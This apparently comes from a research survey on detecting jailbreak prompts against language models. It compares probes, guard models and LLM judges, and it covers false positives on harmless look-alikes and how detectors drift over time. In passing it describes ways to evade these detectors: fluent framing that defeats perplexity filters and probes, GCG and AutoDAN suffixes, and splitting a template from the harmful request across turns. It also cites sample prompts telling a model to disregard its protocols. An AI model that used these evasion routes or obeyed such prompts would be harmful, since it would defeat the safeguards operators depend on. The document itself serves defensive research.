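Adding the other features might not have helped much. Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ, another measure of trend, had nearly identical scores, so using both would mostly count the same evidence twice. All the trend features also failed on the same data. When the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics, the average AUC on the three models fell to between 0.35 and 0.44 for monotonicity and was between 0.32 and 0.42 for Kendall's τ. These features tended to rank the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones, so adding their scores together would produce the same error.

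The study provides little evidence about templates, because most of its harmful prompts are plain requests. The researchers also didn't compare their features with prompt length, which can affect entropy and might explain part of the result.

### Adding structure to an embedding

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* provides the best evidence against adding more features. It keeps the data and the embedding model fixed and adds groups of features one at a time, so it isolates their effect much better than the clinical study does. The first detector is a linear classifier that uses only the prompt's embedding. The second adds the distances from the prompt to the centres of several clusters of harmful examples. The third adds features for clusters in which the second missed many harmful prompts. The fourth adds distances to clusters of harmless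 examples, along with the predictions of the first three.

The table gives the accuracy of each version on three datasets. The last column gives the average accuracy over 12 pairings of four datasets, where the researchers trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another.

| Features | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 94.43% | 95.54% | 82.24% | 70.33% |
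| Plus distances to harmful clusters | 94.55% | 95.49% | 82.02% | 70.44% |
| Plus features for clusters with many misses | 94.49% | 95.52% | 82.06% | 70.78% |
| Plus harmless clusters and earlier predictions | 94.69% | 95.36% | 82.23% | 69.96% |

When the test and training prompts came from the same dataset, adding features to the embedding improved accuracy only on WildGuardMix, by at most 0.26 percentage points, or about 21 of 8,154 test prompts. Every addition slightly reduced accuracy on the other two datasets. AUC rose by less than 0.002 on all three. The version with the most features did worse than the embedding alone when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. The researchers used a single random seed, so differences this small could easily change in another run.

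Even the gain on WildGuardMix came partly from accepting more false alarms. The fullest version missed 4.8% of harmful prompts, down from 6.1%, but wrongly flagged 5.9% of harmless ones, up from 5.0%. Lowering the original classifier's threshold would also have reduced misses and increased false alarms.

The added features probably helped little because the embedding already contained their information. The program computes each feature from the prompt's embedding and clusters of other embeddings, so the features add nothing new about the prompt. Distances can still help a linear classifier by letting it draw a curved boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. Here, a straight boundary worked almost as well because the researchers had already fine-tuned the embedding model to separate the two groups. That fine-tuning raised the basic detector's accuracy by 3.75 to 12.59 percentage points,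 far more than any added feature did.

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, a fine-tuned BERT that learned its own features also did better than the detectors that paired a separate set of features with a classifier.

These results don't rule out a gain from template markers. The prototype study uses "structure" to mean position among clusters, not the layout of the text. A placeholder, a run of capitals or a label near the end of a long prompt could still add information if the embedding model ignores capitals or cuts off long texts. A developer could test this by adding such markers to an embedding classifier and measuring the change in detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

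### A probe and a separate classifier

Combining detectors has worked better when the second one had access to different information. Cunningham and colleagues combined a separate classifier that reads the text of an exchange with a probe, a small classifier that uses the protected model's activations. The model computes those activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 380,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate four-billion-parameter model needs about eight billion.

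One experiment tested three detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The detectors were a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a second classifier about a third the size of the first. Each detector, and each pair of detectors, was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, so that all were compared at the same false positive rate.

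The probe alone did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the Haiku one. To combine two detectors, the researchers took a weighted average of their log-odds:

combined score = α × score of detector 1 + (1 − α) × score of detector 2

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. Adding the probe, which takes little compute, therefore improved on the Haiku classifier more than adding a second text classifier did. The strength of the individual detectors alone does not easily explain this difference.

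To explain this result, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the jailbreak attempts. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did, even though all three detectors were trained on similar data. So when either the probe or the Haiku classifier scored an attempt too low, the other was more likely to score it high.

The researchers chose the weight α on the same exchanges they used for the final score, which makes the combination look slightly better than it would on new data. The effect is probably small, because weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally worked almost as well as the best weighting. The test also used a fixed set of old attacks, which is easier than facing people who are still looking for ways to avoid detection.

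The evidence from live testing is weaker. The production system runs a probe on every exchange and, for those the probe flags, combines its score with a Haiku classifier's at weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous two-stage system, which had no probe. At that earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The new system also protected a different model and refused slightly more ordinary traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. The clearest benefit in production was cost, which fell to about an eighth of the earlier system's.

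Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found a similar benefit at Google DeepMind for requests about cyberattacks. Instead of averaging the scores, they used the probe's result when its score was clearly high or low and sent the remaining queries, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, with false alarms on everyday prompts given the most weight, but the error bars were wide and overlapped, so the improvement is uncertain.

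The errors of the two detectors help explain why they might work well together:

| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreak methods | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks, while Flash did better on stories and gradual conversations. A system that consults Flash only when the probe is unsure can correct some of the probe's misses, but not those where the probe is confident.

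### When the errors differ

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how much a second detector can add. Suppose a system flags a prompt if either of two detectors does. A jailbreak then gets through only if both miss it. If the detectors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of jailbreaks, the share that both miss is

m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

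where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each detector misses 20% of jailbreaks and the misses are independent, both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. If they always miss the same jailbreaks, the figure stays at 20% and the second detector adds nothing.

Two detectors can work in very different ways and still miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often several safeguards for the chatbot Vicuna blocked three versions of 100 harmful requests. The versions were the plain request, the request with a machine-made suffix, and the request with fluent framing sentences added by a search program that took the safeguards into account.

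| Safeguard | Plain | Suffix | Fluent framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Separate guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The perplexity filter and the probe complement each other. Together, they would block at least 89% of the plain requests and all those with a suffix, but none of the fluent prompts. The fluent prompts are also the most like human-written templates, so this pair would be a poor choice for finding templates. Adding the perplexity filter to the guard model would catch the remaining 2% of suffix prompts but no other additional prompts.

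These block rates depend on the model as well as the attack. The same kind of probe on a Llama 2 model blocked 49% of the fluent prompts, so a developer would have to measure the overlap again after changing the protected model.

Two detectors' misses can be correlated even if the detectors don't share a weakness, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, using the same 100 requests. Excluding the guard model, successes against different safeguards had an average correlation of 0.585 across the requests. The correlation fell to 0.171 after they allowed for how easily the unprotected model answered each request. A developer who compares only overall success by topic could therefore reject a useful pair of detectors. The formula needs results for both detectors on the same prompts.

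A system that accepts a flag from either of two detectors works best when they miss different jailbreaks but wrongly flag the same ordinary prompts. If each detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, together they will flag 1% of ordinary prompts if their mistakes coincide and about 2% if their mistakes are independent. A system that requires both flags works best when the detectors miss the same jailbreaks but wrongly flag different ordinary prompts.

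Combining many safeguards can make a system refuse a large share of harmless prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards together, the system refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from measurements of the individual safeguards. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates its answer, so they can have different effects in sequence than alone. A developer therefore has to test the complete system on ordinary prompts as well as on jailbreaks.

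Combining features helps when they make different errors, so that one catches jailbreaks the others miss or rules out false alarms the others would raise. The most promising additions to a structural detector are therefore those that use different evidence, such as a probe, or a behavioural test alongside a trained detector. Another stock phrase from a template the detector already covers is unlikely to add much.

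## Harmless prompts with the same features

Games, business forms and software instructions share many layouts with jailbreak templates. Over-defence is a detector's tendency to flag harmless prompts because they contain words or layouts typical of attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as labelling a harmless sentence malicious because it contains trigger words common in prompt injection. Some false positives instead result from a threshold that is too low or from mislabelled training data, and those need different remedies.

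### Five hard cases

| Harmless prompt | Features it shares with jailbreak prompts | Why it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play game | Persona, points, an order to stay in character | The character is not a way around the model's own rules |
| System prompt | Great length, capitals, bans on certain phrases | The operator wrote it to control the model, which is its job |
| Form letter | Blanks in brackets, fixed wording, a stock closing phrase | Ordinary text fills the blanks |
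| Computer code | Brackets, labels with colons, the word "ignore" | The symbols belong to the programming language |
| Safety researcher's question | A complete jailbreak template | The researcher wants an analysis of the template |

Better rules can prevent some of these false alarms. Web developers use double curly braces to mark where a program should insert a value, so a detector could count them only when they contain a word such as "prompt" or "question". It could also flag a prompt only if it claims that the model is free of its usual rules, a claim that the furniture shop's complaint prompt and most games don't make. An operator can exclude its own system prompt from checking because it knows the text, but that doesn't help a user who pastes a draft system prompt into a chat and asks for edits.

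The researcher's question is the hardest case because the prompt contains a real jailbreak template and differs from an attack only in the short request that accompanies it. If a 60-character request for an explanation precedes a 2,000-character template, the prompt's edit-distance similarity to the stored template is still 0.97. A detector has to work out what the user wants done with the template, which it can't do from structure alone.

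People may also disagree about which prompts are harmless. The test set in *GuardrailAgent* includes harmless role-play prompts that a language model wrote after seeing one example. In that example, a college admissions officer must report on students' racial diversity, faces severe consequences for failing, and wants a way to identify applicants' race. The prompt has a persona, a threat and a demand for a yes-or-no answer, and some reviewers would object to the request itself, so a false-positive rate measured on such prompts depends partly on who labelled them.

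### NotInject and the shortcut from "ignore"

Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure over-defence. They ranked words by frequency in a set of prompt injections and in a set of ordinary prompts, then picked the words that ranked much higher in the injections. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words with no real connection to attacks, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers reviewed them all by hand.

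Every sentence is harmless, so any flag is a false positive. Four open-source prompt injection detectors, including Meta's Prompt Guard, each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences. Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 3 flagged far fewer, but were weak at catching real attacks.

Li and Liu concluded that the detectors had learned to use certain words as a shortcut to a verdict. When they entered "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", a detector from ProtectAI put very high attention weights on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. Attention weights show which words a model draws on as it processes a text, but they are only a rough guide to what caused a verdict.

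Li and Liu ran a more direct test. They trained a detector and then gave it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't carry out an attack, so whenever the detector labeled one an attack, it was relying on a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged words and added these sentences to the training data. The resulting detector, InjecGuard, averaged more than 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary prompts and NotInject.

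That result probably overstates how well the method works, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training sentences and the NotInject sentences from the same instructions. NotInject also tests words rather than layouts, so a detector could get every sentence right and still flag a form letter because of its brackets.

### False positives as trigger words accumulate

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight guard models on NotInject. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether prompts or responses are safe. The table shows the share of harmless sentences that each model flagged.

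| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column covers 113 sentences, so Granite's false positives rise from two to 12 and Qwen3Guard's from none to four. Only Granite's rise is clearly too large to be chance. However, all six models that made errors made the most on sentences with three trigger words.

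These rates are far below the 40% that Li and Liu found, but that doesn't show that detectors have improved. Li and Liu mostly tested prompt injection detectors, whereas these models look for harmful content and have less reason to react to a word like "ignore".

ShieldGemma, which received the two scores of zero, flags very little of anything at its default threshold. Its smallest and largest versions had average F1 scores of about 35 out of 100 on the study's other tests, compared with 85 for LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model. LLaDA-Guard still flagged about 12% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

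### Counting marks and weighing evidence

A detector that adds a point for each suspicious word will give its highest scores to texts that discuss attacks at length, such as security manuals and lessons on prompt injection. Several suspicious features together can still be weak evidence if they often appear together in harmless texts, as in the earlier example of role-play games.

LLaDA-Guard comes closer to weighing the evidence, because it scores the whole text under both possible labels:

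score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

To estimate each term, it hides some of the words and measures how well it can predict them when told the text is unsafe and when told it is safe. A positive score means "unsafe" explains the text better. Every word can move the score in either direction, so the words "this warning appeared in my code" can offset "ignore".

Lek and colleagues also had the same trained model give a direct verdict, and found that scoring the whole text worked better on every dataset they compared. The comparison didn't include NotInject, so the model's lack of errors on those 339 sentences may be partly due to its training data. Its true false-positive rate on such sentences could still be as high as about 0.9%.

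NotInject can't show how often marks accumulate in real harmless prompts, because a language model wrote its sentences to order.

### Training on contrast pairs

The usual remedy for over-defence is to train the classifier on contrast pairs, which match attacks with harmless prompts that have the same surface features. The classifier can't separate them by those features alone, so it has to find another difference.

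*WILDTEAMING at Scale* applies this idea to jailbreaks with its dataset, WildJailbreak. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 plain harmful requests and the same number of harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi. Language models then rewrote both kinds using tactics from real jailbreaks, which produced 82,728 harmful prompts and 78,706 harmless ones. One of the harmless prompts combines a question about why left-handed people face discrimination in some businesses with instructions to discuss this in code words and disregard the model's existing protocols.

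The researchers trained versions of a small chat model on different parts of the dataset, together with general instructions, and tested them on new prompts written like jailbreaks.

| Safety data used in training | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% |

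When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts in jailbreak form. Adding them nearly eliminated these refusals, but the model then let through 1.7% of the attacks instead of 0.2%. The experiment measured a chat model's own refusals, but a separate classifier trained only on harmful examples in jailbreak form could also learn to flag prompts for their form, whether or not they are harmful.

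These labels also change what a classifier learns to detect. By Meta's criterion, a prompt that tells the model to disregard its protocols is an attempted override, whatever it asks about. A classifier trained to allow the question about left-handed people learns to detect harmful requests in jailbreak form rather than jailbreak templates.

*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) builds harmless prompts for particular applications. Each prompt joins two ordinary requests with a phrase containing a trigger word from NotInject. In one, a question about how Python functions work is followed by "once that's obeyed" and a request for a function that prints "Hello, World!" in reverse. Prompt Guard flagged 24% of the Python prompts and more than 99% of the prompts in each of the other five subject areas.

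The researchers then trained a separate version of a detector, CaptureGuard, for each of three of the areas. It flagged at most 2.05% of the harmless prompts and missed at most 0.15% of the attacks, but the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. On NotInject it classified 79% of the sentences correctly, compared with 87% for InjecGuard, and it wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts from another benchmark, WildGuard.

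Kholkar and Ahuja also report that in five areas InjecGuard missed at least 98% of the attacks and flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts. Reversing its verdicts would make it almost perfect in those areas, so someone probably swapped the two labels, and these figures aren't good evidence against InjecGuard.

### Contrast examples that don't carry over

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested how well this kind of training carries over to harmless prompts from other sources. It used 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble prompt injections. People wrote 600 of them to fixed guidelines, and the other 872 came from public collections and cover only security-related topics. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on the standard test but wrongly flagged about a third of the prompts from public collections.

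Adding contrast examples to the training data nearly eliminated false positives on the purpose-written prompts. Most of the false positives on the public prompts remained, and adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. No threshold gave any of the three trained detectors both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. The lowest average false-positive rates that still met the F1 target were between 23% and 28%.

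Prompts with an injection-like structure caused most of the false positives in both groups, so the detectors were still relying on form. Purpose-written examples may be too uniform for detectors to learn anything more general from them. Shire and Kim didn't test whether contrast examples from the same public collections would work better. That is a sensible next test, and an operator could go further by using harmless prompts that its own detector has wrongly flagged.

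The study covers prompt injection and uses deliberately difficult prompts, so the figure of a third does not estimate the false-positive rate in normal use. But it shows that a detector's good result on one set of harmless look-alikes may not carry over to another.

### Separating the goal from the framing

A classifier trained on contrast pairs must learn for itself to distinguish a request from the way it is presented. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to separate the two inside a language model. They call the request the goal and its presentation the framing. For example, the goal might be a guide to cheating in online exams, and the framing might be a film scene in which a character explains the method.

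Researchers built a dataset of 6,269 prompts in which many pairs have the same goal but different framings, or the same framing but different goals. A small network reads the language model's activations and produces two lists of numbers, one for the prompt's goal and one for its framing. Training pushes the goal lists of two prompts closer together if the prompts share a goal, and does the same for their framing lists if they share a framing.

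The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. It compares a prompt's list with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompt if its framing is unusual enough. The threshold is meant to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, no more than about 2% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

The researchers tested it on eight language models. The version that uses the most informative layer of each model averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 67% for JBShield, which requires both a harmful pattern and a jailbreak pattern. When they left some categories of goal out of the reference data and tested on those, the average fell to 74%. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 94% to 65%.

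Goal and framing are only partly separated. On Llama 3, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing lists, and differences in goal explained 18%. Some of FrameShield's accuracy may therefore come from information about the goal that remains in the framing list. This matters because some of the dataset's harmless prompts use the same fictional framings as the harmful ones, and Farzam and colleagues give no separate false-positive rate for them.

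Framing can also change the goal. One harmless goal in the dataset is to describe how cults have indoctrinated people. In the framed version, a novelist wants a chapter with step-by-step recruitment strategies, including ways to wear down a person's boundaries. This prompt is still labeled harmless, although a recruiter could use the answer.

### Is "built like a jailbreak and asks for harm" the best pair?

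JBShield's rule suggests a general way to reduce over-defence by acting only when a prompt is built like a jailbreak and also asks for something harmful. The strongest reason to require both is that harmless look-alikes, such as a quiz with a points system or the furniture shop example, usually meet only the first condition. The rule leaves plainly worded harmful requests to the model's own safety training.

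In an invented example, a structural detector catches 90% of jailbreaks that carry a harmful request and flags 5% of ordinary prompts, while a harm filter catches 80% and flags 2%. If one prompt in 1,000 is such a jailbreak, precision is about 2% for the structural detector alone and 4% for the harm filter alone. If their errors are independent, flagging only the prompts that both detect raises precision to about 42% and still catches 72% of the jailbreaks.

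The structural detector's and harm filter's errors may well not be independent, because many templates are designed to disguise the harmful request, which would make the filter more likely to miss it. If the filter catches only 40% of the jailbreaks that the structural detector flags, the two together catch 36% of all jailbreaks, and their precision falls to about 26%.

A user can also send an empty template, wait for the model to confirm that it has understood, and make the harmful request in the next message. The first message then contains no harmful request, and the second may have no unusual structure, so both tests have to cover the whole conversation. An operator who ignores templates with harmless payloads would also miss people who are trying out a new template before using it.

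Testing for both a jailbreak structure and a harmful request can also flag prompts that only quote a jailbreak. If a safety researcher pastes in a complete jailbreak and asks why it works, both tests can be positive even though the researcher isn't asking the model to carry out the harmful request.

Zhang and colleagues set JBShield's threshold for the jailbreak pattern by comparing jailbreaks with plainly harmful prompts, and didn't use harmless role-play. For one role-play attack, the words most closely associated with the pattern included "character" and "persona", which would also fit many harmless role-playing games. JBShield therefore depends heavily on its harm test to avoid flagging these games.

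A language model can reduce some of these problems by setting aside a prompt's framing before judging harm. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge that does this for public-service chatbots in Singapore. The judge is instructed to disregard any fictional, academic or code-based framing and identify the core request. It also reads the earlier conversation and has to challenge its draft verdict before giving a final one.

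The test used 159 generated attacks and 770 harmless prompts from real chatbots, chosen to include commands that look like attacks. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision and true-positive rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 16% | 4.8% | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI's detector | 40% | 17.3% | 0.04 |
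| Judge using Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 3.9% | 1.5 |
| Judge using GPT-5.1 | 79% | 0.4% | 4.0 |

The judge made far fewer errors of both kinds than the two small classifiers. Le and colleagues didn't test the judge with only the framing step removed, so the gain may come largely from using more capable models or from the other instructions.

On balance, the structural test and the harm test together are a better basis for automatic refusal than structure alone, provided that the harm test assesses the underlying request rather than its framing and takes account of the conversation. The combination is a poor basis for monitoring, where an operator wants to find new templates whatever requests they currently carry, so the structural result is worth recording separately.

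### Refusing, checking again or answering

Shire and Kim contrast blocks by a detector with refusals by the model. A blocked prompt never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing the request. A wrong block is therefore worse than a wrong refusal, and a weak structural signal rarely justifies blocking a prompt.

The same signal can easily justify a second check. In a set of 100,000 prompts that includes 100 harmful jailbreaks, the structural detector from the invented example would flag 90 jailbreaks and about 5,000 ordinary prompts. If the GPT-5.1 judge then performed as it did in Singapore, it would confirm about 71 of those jailbreaks and wrongly refuse about 20 ordinary prompts. About 5% of users would wait an extra four seconds, and nearly all of them would get an answer.

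The cheaper Gemini judge would confirm about 78 jailbreaks but wrongly refuse about 195 ordinary prompts. In either case, the rates could be worse than in the Singapore test, because the structural detector would send the judge only the prompts that look most like attacks.

The second check can return a graded score instead of a yes or no. Le and colleagues convert their judge's verdict and stated confidence into one of six scores, from 0 for a confident "safe" to 1 for a confident "attack". An operator could refuse only prompts at the top of the scale and send those in the middle to a slower model or a human reviewer. If the check finds a known template around a harmless question, the operator can answer the question and log the template.

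## How detectors lose accuracy as templates change

Drift is change over time in the prompts a detector sees, whether or not anyone is trying to evade it. People may switch templates because the old one no longer works on ChatGPT or because a newer one has become popular on a forum. Ordinary prompts drift too. If the furniture shop gave its staff a new complaint prompt, a detector's false-positive rate could jump that morning. In deliberate evasion, by contrast, someone who knows or guesses what the detector checks changes a prompt to get past it.

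Piet and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts and the share of jailbreaks can change, but that the correct label for a given prompt stays the same. A DAN prompt from March is still a jailbreak prompt in December, even if the model now refuses it. Old labels therefore stay valid, and a developer can keep adding to the same training set.

Measuring drift requires dated prompts. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), no split of a single snapshot can reveal drift, and a random split measures something different from a split by date. With a random split, a detector may be trained on December's templates and then tested on those from the previous March, which can't happen in real use.

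### A benchmark with dates

The benchmark in *JailbreaksOverTime* has 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones, dated from February to December 2023. The ordinary prompts come from WildChat, as do 54 of the jailbreaks. About 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, with their posting dates, and the other 3,000 are simulated.

The simulation was necessary because nobody had recorded how often people used each template on JailbreakChat. Piet and colleagues collected 188 archived copies of the site and followed the votes for 76 templates. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks, each with an equal chance of coming from a "novice" or an "experienced" user. The chance of drawing template i was

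wᵢ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

where m is the number of templates available that day. For a novice, w is the template's net votes, because novices are likely to find whatever is well known. For an experienced user, w is the rate at which those votes are rising. Negative values count as zero. A template enters the pool only on its peak day for votes, so the benchmark leaves out any slower spread before that.

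Most of the drift in the benchmark therefore comes from changes in the popularity of 76 known texts, and those changes are based on assumptions about how people choose between the texts. The researchers included only single-message, human-written, universal jailbreaks. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it, so the results don't measure evasion.

### Nine months without retraining

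To measure the effect of drift, the researchers trained their Llama detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, it missed 4.2%.

This loss is modest compared with what can happen when a detector is given prompts from a different source. NVIDIA's random forest, for example, missed 81% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat. The decline was also gradual. The Llama detector's confidence on new jailbreaks fell over several months, but it still labelled most of them correctly.

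### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Because the drift was slow, Piet and colleagues could update the detector without new human labels. Their method, self-training, works as follows:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives during the next week.
3. The developer adds those prompts to the training set and treats the detector's labels as correct.
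4. The developer trains a new detector on everything collected so far and uses it for the following week.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat every week.

With weekly self-training, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining on human labels for every prompt gave the same result.

A detector can learn new versions of a template from its own labels. If someone replaces a third of a template's wording, the old detector still recognises the rest and labels the prompt correctly, though with less confidence. Retraining on that label teaches it the new wording, which helps it recognise the next version even if little of the original text remains. *MORPH* (2024), a study of malware detection, gives the same reason for using self-training when data change gradually.

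### When self-training fails

If the detector labels a new jailbreak template as ordinary, the next detector learns from that wrong label. *ADAPT* (2025), also about malware, calls this self-poisoning. The risk is greater if the first detector is weak or if prompts change a lot between updates. Piet and colleagues tested both conditions. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

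| Initial human labels | Retraining | Using its own labels | Using human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Self-training every two months gave no benefit over a detector with one week of initial data and no retraining, which caught 95.5% of jailbreak prompts. The self-trained detector that started from one week of data also couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Infrequent updates worked better with more initial data. With a full month of initial labels, monthly self-training did as well as weekly self-training on the last month of data.

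Attempts to reduce computation also caused problems. When the researchers retrained the detector on only the half of the prompts it classified with the least confidence, it caught 97.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly less than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. This is probably because those prompts are mislabeled most often. A detector that needed less computation, because only a final layer was trained on top of a fixed Llama model, fell from 96.4% to 95.6% with self-training but reached 99.9% with human labels. It could therefore adapt to the drift, but the labels it generated weren't accurate enough. The researchers ran each variation only once, so differences of about one percentage point may be chance.

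The benchmark's high base rate probably made self-training look safer than it would be in deployment. If a detector catches 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts, about 99.5% of its jailbreak labels in this benchmark are correct. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about half would be wrong. Piet and colleagues didn't test self-training at such a low base rate. An operator could have people check the flagged prompts before each update, which at that rate would mean reading about 200 for every 100,000 received. Checking would remove the false positives from the training set but wouldn't find the jailbreaks the detector missed.

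### Testing what a template does

Self-training can't help much with a template that looks nothing like earlier ones. For this case, Piet and colleagues designed active monitoring, which tests a template's effect instead of its wording. It swaps ten other harmful requests into the template and counts the kinds of harm in the replies.

The program counts kinds of harm rather than harmful replies because a single-purpose jailbreak may make all ten replies harmful. In that case, the model keeps answering the original request, so the replies contain the same kind of harm. When a prompt has no working jailbreak, the model should refuse most of the ten requests. Only a universal jailbreak should produce many kinds of harm. The researchers chose ten requests that two open models, Mistral and Vicuna, refused when asked plainly but answered when a known jailbreak came first.

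The test caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful output, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This accuracy stayed constant over the ten months because the test doesn't depend on a template's wording. Some misses were templates so long that they nearly filled Mistral's context window, leaving little room for a reply. False positives included harmful requests that Mistral answered without any jailbreak, and harmless prompts containing words such as "wound" that the harm detector is sensitive to.

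The advantage over the trained detector appeared with two automated attacks that weren't in the benchmark, GCG and AutoDAN. Both search automatically for text that gets past a model's training, and GCG adds this text as a gibberish suffix. The researchers made 24 GCG suffixes and 32 AutoDAN suffixes and combined each with 50 harmful requests. The last two columns show the share of the harmful cases that each method detected.

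| Attack | Prompts that drew a harmful reply | Active monitoring | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 77% | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 74% | 79% | 14% |

Active monitoring caught 40% of all AutoDAN prompts and 59% of all GCG prompts, including failed attacks, while the trained detector caught 9% and 12%. These attacks differ far more from 2023 forum templates than a typical new forum template would, so the test measures the effect of a sudden change, not ordinary drift.

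Combining the two methods barely helped on familiar attacks. The trained detector alone caught 99.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, and adding active monitoring raised those figures to 99.9% and 1.1%. Active monitoring caught about 43% of the jailbreaks the trained detector missed, but there were few of them. On the new attacks, the combination would catch at least as many jailbreaks as active monitoring alone, which caught several times as many as the trained detector.

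Active monitoring can start only after the model gives a harmful reply, and checking each suspicious prompt requires ten more replies. If jailbreaks were rare, most of its flags would be wrong. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to find possible new jailbreaks for analysts to review. Analysts can then add confirmed examples to the trained detector's data.

### Detectors that have never seen the template

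Other researchers test for sudden change by withholding whole groups of prompts from training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. With the usual random split, a probe on a Llama model had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin withheld each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

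One cause was that the probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Several datasets contained only attacks or only ordinary prompts, so their formatting could reveal whether a prompt was an attack. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. A probe would therefore lose part of its evidence if a new template used the same trick without the old formatting. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight in training, but none closed the gap.

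Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found that detection transfers even less well between types of attack. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which prompts would succeed. On attack methods included in training, accuracy was above 80% for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. When the researchers withheld each of the ten most successful methods from training in turn, accuracy on the withheld method often fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Ministral, which had no specific safety training, was an exception.

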